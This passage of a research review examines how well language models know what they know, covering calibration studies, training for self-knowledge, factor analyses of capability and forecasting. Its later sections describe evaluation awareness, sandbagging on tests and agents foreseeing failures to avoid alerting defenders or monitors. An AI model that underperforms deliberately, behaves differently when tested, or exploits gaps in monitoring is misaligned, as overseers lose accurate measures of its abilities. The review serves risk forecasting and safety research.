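To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning before the model stated its confidence. The model's AUROC on trivia was 0.782 with the full reasoning and 0.689 with none. Cutting the part where the model assessed its own confidence lowered AUROC to 0.763. Cutting the alternatives it had explored and the steps it had retraced lowered it more, to 0.734, so that exploration helped more than the self-assessment did.

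Removing phrases such as "maybe" improved one part of self-knowledge and damaged another. AUROC rose to 0.837, but calibration error also rose, from 0.042 to 0.109. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. These two values separated right answers from wrong ones well, because answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong, but that also meant 65% was too high.

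Much of this self-knowledge may come from text that anyone can read. If a model writes down two candidate answers, that text is evidence of uncertainty available to both the model and its user. Moran and Whiting gave a simple statistical classifier only surface features of the text in which models reasoned about their confidence. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted the models' success better than their own yes-or-no judgements did, so the written reasoning contained useful information that the models had not used.

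### When reasoning makes self-assessment worse

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, by Sha and colleagues (2026), reports five experiments on 17 models and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Larger models reasoned better, but they weren't reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to long, deterministic reasoning, which raised accuracy but made self-evaluation harder. Distillation, which trains small models on large models' reasoning, passed the impairment on to the small models.

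Distillation doesn't always have this effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also learned from a larger model's reasoning, but its AUROC was slightly higher than its ordinary counterpart's on both factual datasets that Yoon and colleagues used. The disagreement more likely comes from the kind of task, since Liu and colleagues point out that Sha and colleagues tested only digit manipulation.

Longer reasoning may help a model assess its own answers mainly when it produces alternatives. When a model is asked who founded a city, its reasoning may produce two names, and the conflict between them is a useful warning that the answer could be wrong. When the same model reverses a long number, it follows one procedure and has no competing answers to compare. If it drops a digit halfway through, the remaining steps can still look orderly and lead to a confident mistake.

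Yoon and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Extending a model's reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end did not reliably improve calibration, so length alone wasn't enough. All three exceptions to their main result concerned AUROC, and two were in mathematics. But most of the reasoning models had a higher AUROC in mathematics than their ordinary counterparts, so calculation doesn't always worsen self-assessment.

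Yoon and colleagues offer an explanation for the exceptions, all of which came from multiple-choice tests. An ordinary model tended to report 95% confidence if the answer it had worked out was among the options. If it wasn't, the model picked the nearest option and reported 85%. They call the resulting advantage in AUROC "unearned". That seems too harsh, because failing to find its answer among the options is a good reason for a model to report lower confidence, and the reasoning models saw the same options.

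How researchers measure confidence also matters. In *Thinking Mode Induces Confidence Compression in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,000 trivia questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC of token probabilities in all three models. For Qwen3-8B, the drop was 0.231. The variance of this confidence measure also shrank to 16% of its level without reasoning.

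Accuracy and AUROC moved in opposite directions here with the parameters unchanged. This is weaker evidence of a dissociation than it looks, because once a model has written its conclusion, it only has to copy the answer out, so the answer's tokens become highly probable however doubtful the reasoning was. Smaller variance in these probabilities can't lower AUROC by itself, because AUROC depends only on their order. The small differences that remained must also have predicted correctness less well. The model may still have expressed doubts in its reasoning, which this measure doesn't cover.

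Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, which can reflect the whole reasoning text. Reasoning can move the signs of doubt from the answer's token probabilities into the text before it, so their result and this one are compatible, even though both used trivia questions.

Better monitoring does not guarantee better control of reasoning. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) compares confidence before and after reasoning in nine models on 100 questions. Confidence usually tracked accuracy more closely after reasoning, as expected when a model can review a finished attempt. But no model consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, which is sensible, while several open-weight models wrote more.

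### From base model to assistant

Pretraining gives token probabilities a reason to match reality. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, the first answer that a model considers is right 70% of the time and the second is right the other 30%. If the model gives the first answer probability p, its average loss in pretraining is:

average loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model does best when its probability equals the real frequency. Now suppose that post-training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer. The average reward is:

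average reward = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose a model is rewarded for correct answers, and its best answer to a question is right 70% of the time. It earns the most reward on average by always giving that answer, so its token probability no longer shows the 30% chance of being wrong. Developers can limit this effect by penalising the model for drifting too far from its pretrained version. Raters who prefer confident wording could also make the model's stated confidence less accurate.

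If post-training raises all the probabilities but keeps their order, it harms calibration and leaves discrimination intact. Cacioli's corrected data on Llama-3-8B roughly fit this. On trivia, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.847 in the base model and 0.833 in the instruction-tuned version. Normalised information on trivia was also higher in the base model (0.300 versus 0.263). On Natural Questions it was higher in the instruction-tuned version (0.157 versus 0.145), so the small difference on trivia isn't a general loss.

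The ROC curve changed more in shape than in the area under it (AUROC). Cacioli redrew the curve with both axes converted to positions on a bell curve, which puts the points close to a straight line. The line's slope is 1.18 for the base model and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned one. Based on these lines, a strict user who lets through only 5% of the wrong answers keeps about 42% of the instruction-tuned model's right answers and 37% of the base model's. A lenient user who lets through half of the wrong answers keeps about 90% of the instruction-tuned model's right answers and 95% of the base model's. The instruction-tuned model is therefore better for the strict user, despite its lower AUROC.

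These results come from one pair of models, and instruction tuning involves more than human feedback, so we can't tell from them which stage of post-training caused the change. Liu and colleagues think the effect of post-training on metacognition is generally not well established, although they list human feedback among the causes of overconfidence. Some evidence also suggests that post-trained models can express confidence well. Moran and Whiting cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which the numerical confidence stated by chat models trained on human feedback could be better calibrated than token probabilities.

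Preference training may make a model overconfident about its answers, but it can improve other kinds of self-knowledge. For example, it gave OLMo-3.1-32B the ability to report injected concepts reliably.

### Training a model to know what it knows

Developers can also train for self-knowledge directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, by Park and colleagues, does this with two separate conversations. In one, the model answers a trivia question. In the other, it says only whether it knows the answer. The training rewards each pair of replies as follows:

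| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If only agreement between the two replies counted, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and always claiming ignorance. The extra reward for right answers prevents this. With it, a model that can answer 40% of the questions earns an average of 1 by always claiming ignorance, 0.8 by always claiming knowledge, and 1.4 by claiming knowledge for exactly the questions it can answer.

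The usual training method traces a reward back through the calculation that produced it, which is difficult when the reward depends on two separate conversations. Park and colleagues use an evolution strategy instead. They make N copies of the model, add random noise ε_i to the parameters θ of each, and score every copy. They then move the original parameters towards the noise that did well:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ F_i ε_i

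F_i is a copy's reward relative to the other copies, and α sets the size of the step. Repeating this step many times gave large improvements in all five open models. The d′ in the table below measures discrimination by comparing how often a model claims to know the answer to questions it gets right with how often it does so for questions it gets wrong.

| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
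|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |

The smallest Qwen model is the clearest case of training making a model much better at judging what it knows without making it better at trivia. Before and after training, it claimed to know about 58% of the answers it got right. The share of its wrong answers that it claimed to know fell from about 50% to 23%, while its accuracy fell by a point.

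Before training, d′ rose with size across the three Qwen models. Afterwards, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was level with the 7-billion-parameter one. Testing only the original models would have suggested that self-knowledge grows with scale, when the small models mostly had not been trained to report it. All three trained models also roughly matched GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). That comparison favors the Qwen models, because they had trained on the same kind of question and because the commercial models are right far more often, so the mistakes they do make are harder to spot.

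Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other datasets, to languages other than English, and to a prompt that gives the model the option of saying it doesn't know. They also taught a model invented facts, then trained its self-knowledge on real trivia. The model became better at judging which of the invented facts it knew, though that training hadn't included them and it couldn't have relied on how famous they were. This makes shared difficulty a less likely explanation, but comparing the model with a second one that had learned the same facts would test this more directly.

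It is less clear whether the training leaves other abilities unchanged. Four of the five models became more accurate at trivia, but the reward encouraged that, and trivia accuracy doesn't show whether reasoning got worse. A small share of the parameter changes accounts for most of the gain in self-knowledge, and Park and colleagues suggest that these parameters might belong to a specialised network. To support that, someone would have to undo those changes and show that only self-knowledge gets worse.

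### A failed training run and a study of compression

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli had found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct was worst at judging its science answers, so he trained it on 651 science examples meant to raise its confidence in right answers. The average gap in confidence between right and wrong science answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152. Training on geography instead widened the gap almost as much, to 0.133.

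But meta-d′, his measure of how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, did not improve. The gap can widen without better sorting, because moving every confidence score twice as far from the average doubles the gap but leaves the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. The null result is also too imprecise to rule out a large improvement or a large loss. Meta-d′ in science started at 0.66, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.46 to 0.42.

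The study ended up being about compression because Cacioli had used different precisions at different stages. He had chosen science using a quantised model, which stores its parameters at lower precision to save memory, in this case about 5 bits each. His software couldn't compress the trained models in the same way, so he tested them at 16 bits. He then ran the original model on the same 3,000 questions at both precisions, and the subjects ranked quite differently by M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′).

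| Subject | M-ratio, about 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, about 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

Arts moved from last place to first on the M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two M-ratio columns. The rankings in those columns give −0.20, but the difference hardly matters with four subjects. The AUROC ranking stayed the same. He concluded that compression had changed the ratio without changing the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

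These questions were open-ended trivia, so the M-ratio figures have the flaw that later led him to abandon the ratio. At the lower precision, d′ ranks the four subjects in the same order as AUROC, which is what we would expect if d′ measures confidence instead of skill at trivia. The large reordering of the subjects by M-ratio is therefore not evidence that compression changes which subjects the model has better self-knowledge in.

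The AUROC results don't depend on that ratio. Averaged over the four subjects, AUROC was 0.657 at the lower precision and 0.666 at the higher one, so mild compression barely affected discrimination in this model. Compression may harm calibration more. Cacioli cites work by Proskurina and colleagues in which compression to 4 bits increased calibration error and mostly affected answers the model was already unsure of.

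### Describing a habit learned in training

Some training changes what a model could truthfully say about its behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model to take the riskier bet in thousands of gambles, using examples that never mention risk. If the developer then asks the model how cautious it is, and it replies that it tends to take risks, it has described a habit that none of the examples stated. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could report learned behaviours in this way without having seen examples of such reports.

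Liu and colleagues describe research on this ability as limited. They add that the ability seems to appear early in training and that a single pattern in the activations can account for it. Such a pattern would be evidence of a separate mechanism only if altering it changed the model's description of its habit without changing the habit.

Giving such a description takes a good deal of inference. The model must find what thousands of examples have in common, connect that with a word like "cautious", and apply the result to a question that looks nothing like a gamble. It could use the same steps to work out a stranger's attitude to risk from a list of their bets. A model that is poor at drawing general conclusions should therefore be poor at describing its own habits.

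An older experiment tested the opposite step, from a description to the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The researchers then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so the model had to combine the two facts and reply in German, without writing out any steps first.

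The models failed after ordinary training on the descriptions. They succeeded when trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, although they did less well when they had to combine two facts than when the prompt named the chatbot. They still beat an untrained model, which scored 2%, when only a tenth of the training examples were paraphrases and the rest were repeats. Accuracy rose with size in both model families tested, GPT-3 and LLaMA-1.

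The ability that improves with size here is general inference, which is why Berglund and colleagues treat it as a building block of a model's awareness of its own situation. The trend supports the by-product hypothesis for self-descriptions that rely on such inference. But the effect of paraphrasing shows that a model can be trained on the necessary facts and still be unable to use them, and that developers can change this without making the model larger.

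The chatbots were also imaginary, so the models were not describing themselves. Berglund and colleagues distinguish knowing facts about a model from knowing that one is that model. A model trained on every published test of its weaknesses could still fail to apply the results to itself if its training and prompt didn't give it enough information to work out which model it was.

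## Predicting self-knowledge from general capability

Each training experiment changes one model at a time. To find out whether self-knowledge is statistically separate from general capability, researchers have to measure how closely the two are correlated across many models. If benchmark scores predict self-knowledge well, researchers can also use forecasts of how capable next year's models will be to estimate how well those models will judge themselves.

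### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis begins with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. The first step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in law and programming, one hidden quantity might account for all of these correlations. The method supposes that each score is a multiple of this quantity plus a remainder:

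score_i = λ_i × f + e_i

Here f is the model's position on the hidden factor, and e_i covers luck and any skill that only test i requires. The loading λ_i measures how strongly scores on test i reflect the factor. When all scores are in standard deviations, the loading equals the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains.

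Researchers then find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Correlations well above that product mean that a second factor is needed. Researchers often run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the factors that explain more variation than the corresponding factors from the random numbers.

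Suppose someone adds two tests of self-knowledge to the table, and each loads 0.6 on the general factor. If general capability is all they share, their correlation should be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it is 0.70, the tests also share something else. That could be self-knowledge, or it could be a habit that affects both tests, such as always claiming high confidence.

### One factor or three

An early analysis of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than a single general one. It used the scores of 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and the three factors explained 82% of the variation. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the basic ability to predict text. Correlations between the factors ranged from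 0.22 to 0.51.

All three rose with model size, but instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning (correlation 0.44) and worse prediction of ordinary text (−0.50). Two abilities that both grow with size can therefore move in opposite directions after the same kind of post-training, as the partial-independence hypothesis predicts for self-knowledge and test scores. But with so few models, the factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

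Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks of science, programming, mathematics, instruction following and similar skills. One factor was enough to summarise the scores, and it explains 75% of their variation (the average of the ten squared loadings). The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

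The two results are compatible because a factor analysis can only find what its tests measure. The 2023 text-prediction factor came mainly from tests of how well a model predicts text, and the newer set includes no tests of that or of self-knowledge. The 75% is good evidence that the benchmarks developers usually report have a lot in common, but not evidence about whether self-knowledge has much in common with them.

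### What the general factor measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies two standard requirements to benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with tests of other abilities. A strong general factor makes the second requirement hard to meet. If a mathematics test correlates with a history quiz as strongly as with another mathematics test, the scores give us no reason to think the first test measures mathematical ability in particular.

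Kearns argues that the dominant factor in these analyses often stands in for model size. Psychologists don't have this problem because people have no parameter count. In his alternative statistical model, size influences several capabilities, which the scores measure with some error. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard of open models better than an ordinary factor model did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

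Size can't be the whole explanation, though. Kearns describes Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 open models, in which a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores. Parameter count explained only about 25% of the differences between models on that factor. Some of the rest presumably comes from the amount and quality of training data, which also vary between models of the same size.

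Self-knowledge and reasoning can be correlated simply because both improve with model size. If each had a correlation of 0.7 with size and they had nothing else in common, they would still have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. A researcher who saw this might mistakenly conclude that better reasoning brings better self-knowledge. To account for the effect of size, researchers can compare models of similar size, or add size to the analysis as Kearns does.

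### Analyses that include self-knowledge

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, on text versions of 13 psychology tasks. Two of the tasks were about metacognition. In one, the model answered two-option questions and rated its confidence. In the other, it classified strings of letters by their grammar and placed a low or high wager on each answer. Both tasks were scored by AUROC.

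The models' scores on the 13 tasks shared two dimensions, and the first closely followed model size. The researchers then tested whether grouping tasks by kind helped predict scores. They left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task, first using only the main dimension of the other 12 tasks, then adding the average score on the other tasks in the same group. Groups such as "working memory" and "metacognition" improved the predictions no more reliably than random groups of the same size.

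That result counts against treating these labels as names of separate abilities in models, but it covers five groups together, so it is weak evidence about self-knowledge in particular. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same wager, so their AUROC on that task was 0.5 regardless of their self-knowledge. Stated confidence was only slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.573. When most models score close to chance, the few differences between them are largely noise, which no factor can explain. Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers considerably better, so an analysis that used them might give a different result.

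In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call awareness "a distinct capability" that progress in reasoning does not necessarily improve. Their benchmark scores 18 models on 15 functions in four groups: metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. But they also report that larger and more advanced models tend to score higher. Overall scores range from 45.8 to 66.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top and small or early models generally near the bottom.

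The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of how much the four groups have in common. Between models, the standard deviation is 6.8 to 9.6 points within each group and 6.5 points for the average of the four. The researchers take this as a sign that no single group dominates, but an average almost always varies less than its parts. For four parts with the same standard deviation s and an average correlation r:

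standard deviation of the average = s × √((1 + 3r) / 4)

If s is about 8.2, the middle of the reported range, a value of 6.5 for the average implies an r of about 0.5. The four kinds of awareness therefore overlap a good deal, about as much as the tasks in the 2023 analysis did.

A bigger difficulty is what the benchmark counts as self-knowledge. One part asks a model for its favourite ice cream flavour ten times and rewards consistency, so a model that always writes its most likely answer gets full marks without knowing anything about itself. Another part asks a model whether it can solve each problem and scores how often its yes-or-no answer is right. A model that solves 20% of the problems and always says no scores 80, while one that solves 60% and always says yes scores 60, although neither can tell which problems it can solve. The situational group includes tests of planning and causal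 inference, which are reasoning tests by most definitions. The overall score could therefore correlate with general capability, or fail to, for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge.

### Comparing models with people

Human abilities tend to correlate with one another even where they are separable, as Burnell and colleagues note. It is tempting to take the correlation between intelligence and metacognition in people and expect about the same in models. But a correlation depends on how much the members of a group differ. If the underlying relationship stays the same and capability varies u times as much in a new group, the correlation r becomes:

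r_new = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

The largest model that Hou and colleagues tested has almost 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, and no group of people varies that widely. Suppose general capability and self-knowledge have a correlation of 0.3 in some group of people. If capability varied four times as much among the models as among those people, the same relationship would produce a correlation of 0.78 among the models.

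Forecasters mostly care about the newest models, and general capability can predict self-knowledge much less well among these than across all models. A correlation of 0.7 across models of every size falls to 0.31 among leading models whose capability varies only a third as much. A chart that runs from small, old models to large, new ones can therefore make self-knowledge look very predictable but be of little help in choosing between this year's best models.

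Comparisons between models' and people's scores are easier to interpret. On the same questions, people's confidence had an AUROC of 0.714, while the models' average was 0.573. In the AwarenessBench study, 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students answered some of the questions. The best model's overall score of 66.8 was about the same as the engineers' 66.7, but most models scored well below people in metacognition and self-awareness. These results suggest that self-knowledge is weaker than other abilities in current models, but they don't show whether models that are better in other abilities also have more self-knowledge.

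### How far to trust a correlation

Many studies of self-knowledge test 20 models or fewer. Suppose 20 models show a correlation of 0.5 between benchmark scores and self-knowledge. To find the margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation to a scale on which the error is roughly the same size everywhere:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

A correlation of 0.5 has a Fisher z of 0.549. With 20 models, the standard error of z is 0.243, so its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.02, which corresponds to correlations from about 0.07 to 0.77. The true correlation could be close to zero or strong enough to satisfy most supporters of the by-product hypothesis.

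In a real example, Haznitrama and colleagues designed three tests of basic cognitive skills and found a correlation of 0.86 between the combined score and an average of ordinary benchmarks. They conclude that their tests measure something related to general capability but distinct from it. With only ten models, the confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the correlation alone can't show how distinct what they measure is from general capability. The formula for the interval also assumes that the models are independent, but models from one family are often closely related. If 20 models came from six families and the members of each were nearly identical, the interval would be closer to −0.52 to 0.93.

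Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. A test's reliability is the correlation that two equally good versions of it would have with each other. Suppose a test of self-knowledge has a reliability of 0.7, a set of benchmarks has a reliability of 0.9, and their observed correlation is 0.7. The correlation without measurement error would be:

0.7 / √(0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.88

Squaring the observed correlation suggests that capability explains 49% of the differences in self-knowledge. After correcting for unreliability, it explains 78%. Someone who ignored reliability could mistake noise in a test for evidence that the two abilities are partly independent. But the correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a faulty scoring program affects both, the shared errors can inflate the correlation instead of lowering it.

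Even a respectable correlation improves a forecast less than most people expect. If a forecaster uses capability to predict self-knowledge, the standard error shrinks by this factor:

√(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.6 leaves √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 of the forecaster's error, a reduction of only 20%. If AUROC varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.05, a forecaster with no information about a model would be right within about 0.10 in 95% of cases, and knowing its benchmark scores would narrow this to 0.08. Halving the error takes a correlation of 0.87. Correcting for measurement error doesn't help, because the forecaster has to work with the benchmark scores as they are.

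### Does evaluation awareness grow with size?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters for forecasts of every other ability, because if a model behaves differently during tests, its results are a worse guide to how it will behave in use. Evaluation awareness should follow general capability at least as closely as any other kind of self-knowledge does, which should make it one of the easier kinds to forecast. A model can often recognise a test from the prompt alone, using general knowledge of what tests look like, and an outside observer could do the same.

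*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found the expected trend in 15 models from the Gemma, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It excluded Qwen models because their awareness patterns looked anomalous, and it linked the anomaly to reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark questions. The exclusion may have been justified, but leaving out a family because its results look odd also makes a trend look more regular.

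*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) later tested whether evaluation awareness follows a power law, in which each doubling of model size multiplies it by the same amount. The study looked for a signal of evaluation awareness in the activations of 11 models from three families and found one, but in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 the best AUROC either rose and fell or only fell as model size increased. Two checks gave no sign that memorised benchmarks explained the pattern. Both studies tested Gemma models, though from different generations, so their disagreement isn't only about Qwen.

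A power law would be a risky basis for a long-range forecast because AUROC cannot exceed 1. If AUROC were 0.70 at 1 billion parameters and 0.80 at 10 billion, a power law through those points would give 0.91 at 100 billion and 1.04 at a trillion.

Models of different sizes may also use different cues to detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that small models recognise tests by the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation, though the largest Gemma model in the study has only 12 billion parameters. If this is right, a score based on format cues measures the ability small models use but misses part of a different ability in larger ones. The score could then stay flat across model sizes even if larger models are better at recognising tests. A developer who removed the obvious signs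 of a test would also fool small models more than large ones.

We also can't infer much about behaviour from a signal in the activations. The 2026 study of 11 models found mismatches between the two that differed between model families. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they added the activation pattern for prompts that announce scoring to the models' activations. Two of the models then wrote less formally, though one would expect someone sitting an exam to write more formally.

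There is less evidence on commercial models, since outsiders can't read their activations. AwarenessBench asks them directly, for example whether their answer to a text would probably be used to evaluate their abilities. The median model beat all three groups of people on only one function, identifying the stage a model is in, such as testing or ordinary use. Models have read far more benchmark questions than most people, so this result may reflect their reading more than any insight into themselves. But it suggests that evaluation awareness is more developed than most of what the benchmark covers.

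### Asking a model what it can do

Testing models on long tasks is expensive, so a developer might ask a model which tasks it could finish and use its answers to forecast its abilities. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested on coding tasks was overconfident, so taking such predictions literally would overstate what a model can do.

If a model is overconfident in a consistent way, a developer can correct for it. Suppose that, on a sample of tasks, the model solves 55% of those it gives a 90% chance of success and 30% of those it gives a 70% chance. It then gives 60 of 100 untested tasks a 90% chance and the other 40 a 70% chance. Its predictions add up to 82 successes, but the corrected predictions add up to 45. This correction doesn't change the model, and it requires only that the model succeed more often on tasks it rates higher.

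But the correction is specific to one model and one kind of task. Trends in overconfidence differed between model families in the same experiment, so a correction from an older model or another developer may be badly off. Longer tasks are a further problem, because small errors multiply. If a model predicts a 95% chance of success on each step of a 20-step job, the implied chance of finishing the job is 36%. If its real success rate is 90% per step and it can't recover from mistakes, it will finish only 12% of such jobs, about a third of the predicted rate.

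*MIRROR* (2026) proposes a benchmark that divides self-knowledge into four levels. At the first level, a model estimates its chance of correctly answering questions in a single subject. The second tests whether its calibration carries over to tasks that implicitly require the same skill. At the third, the model predicts its performance on tasks that combine several skills, and the fourth tests whether it acts on what it knows. Most of the confidence studies belong at the first level, while forecasts of new abilities depend on the second and third.

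### Threats that require an agent to foresee its failures

Researchers use threat models, descriptions of how an AI system could cause serious harm, to decide which abilities to watch. Some threat models assume that the agent knows when it will fail. In a cyberattack, for instance, one failed step can alert defenders, so Barkan and colleagues argue that an agent that can predict its failures has more potential for misuse.

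This effect can be large. For example, an agent might be capable of 10 out of 100 tasks. If it attempts 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 it can't do, 77% of its attempts fail. If better self-knowledge cuts the 27 to 4, only a third fail. The agent is no more capable than before, so its scores on ordinary benchmarks would not change.

Barkan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test. To reach a chosen score, the model has to know which questions it can answer. Suppose a model aims for 50 right answers out of 100 and believes it can answer 90 of the questions, but can answer only 60 of those. If it picks 50 of the 90 at random to answer properly and deliberately fails the rest, it will get only about 33 right. The researchers expect that such errors would be large and probably detectable in the models they tested,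 but add that calibration could improve quickly in future models.

### What each hypothesis implies for a forecast

Suppose a group of current models has an average AUROC of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a new model's general capability is one standard deviation above the group's average. The best forecast of the new model's AUROC is 0.70 + r × 0.05, where r is the correlation between capability and AUROC.

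Under the by-product hypothesis, r might be 0.9, which gives a forecast of about 0.745, with a 95% range of 0.70 to 0.79. A forecaster could extend the capability trend and expect self-knowledge to rise with it. In threat models, agents capable of harmful tasks would then also become good at recognising the ones they can't do. Overconfidence couldn't be relied on to keep exposing capable agents, but forecasters could at least use benchmark scores to anticipate when it would stop doing so.

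If self-knowledge is partly independent, its correlation with general capability (r) might be only 0.4. The forecast then drops to 0.72 and the range widens to 0.63 to 0.81, so the new model could easily be worse at judging itself than the average current one. Knowing how the developer trained the model would improve the forecast more than having more precise benchmark scores. A developer who trained a large agent to judge what it knows, as Park and colleagues did with small models, could suddenly change its risk without the change showing up in benchmark scores. Evaluators would have to test self-knowledge separately for each release, and again after further training.

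The shared-difficulty hypothesis allows the same forecast for AUROC as the by-product hypothesis, since more capable models should be better at recognising hard questions. Unlike the by-product hypothesis, it also suggests that other models could predict which tasks a new model will manage. If models largely share one scale of difficulty, as Moran and Whiting concluded, a developer could ask several existing models and get predictions nearly as accurate as the new model's own.

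This would also be the least worrying result for threat models that depend on an agent foreseeing its own failures. The agent could identify tasks that are generally hard, but a monitoring system with the same task description could predict the agent's failures about as well. That holds only while both have the same information, and an agent that has already tried part of a task, or has worked through it in reasoning the monitor can't read, may have information about its chances of success that no outside estimate of difficulty would include.
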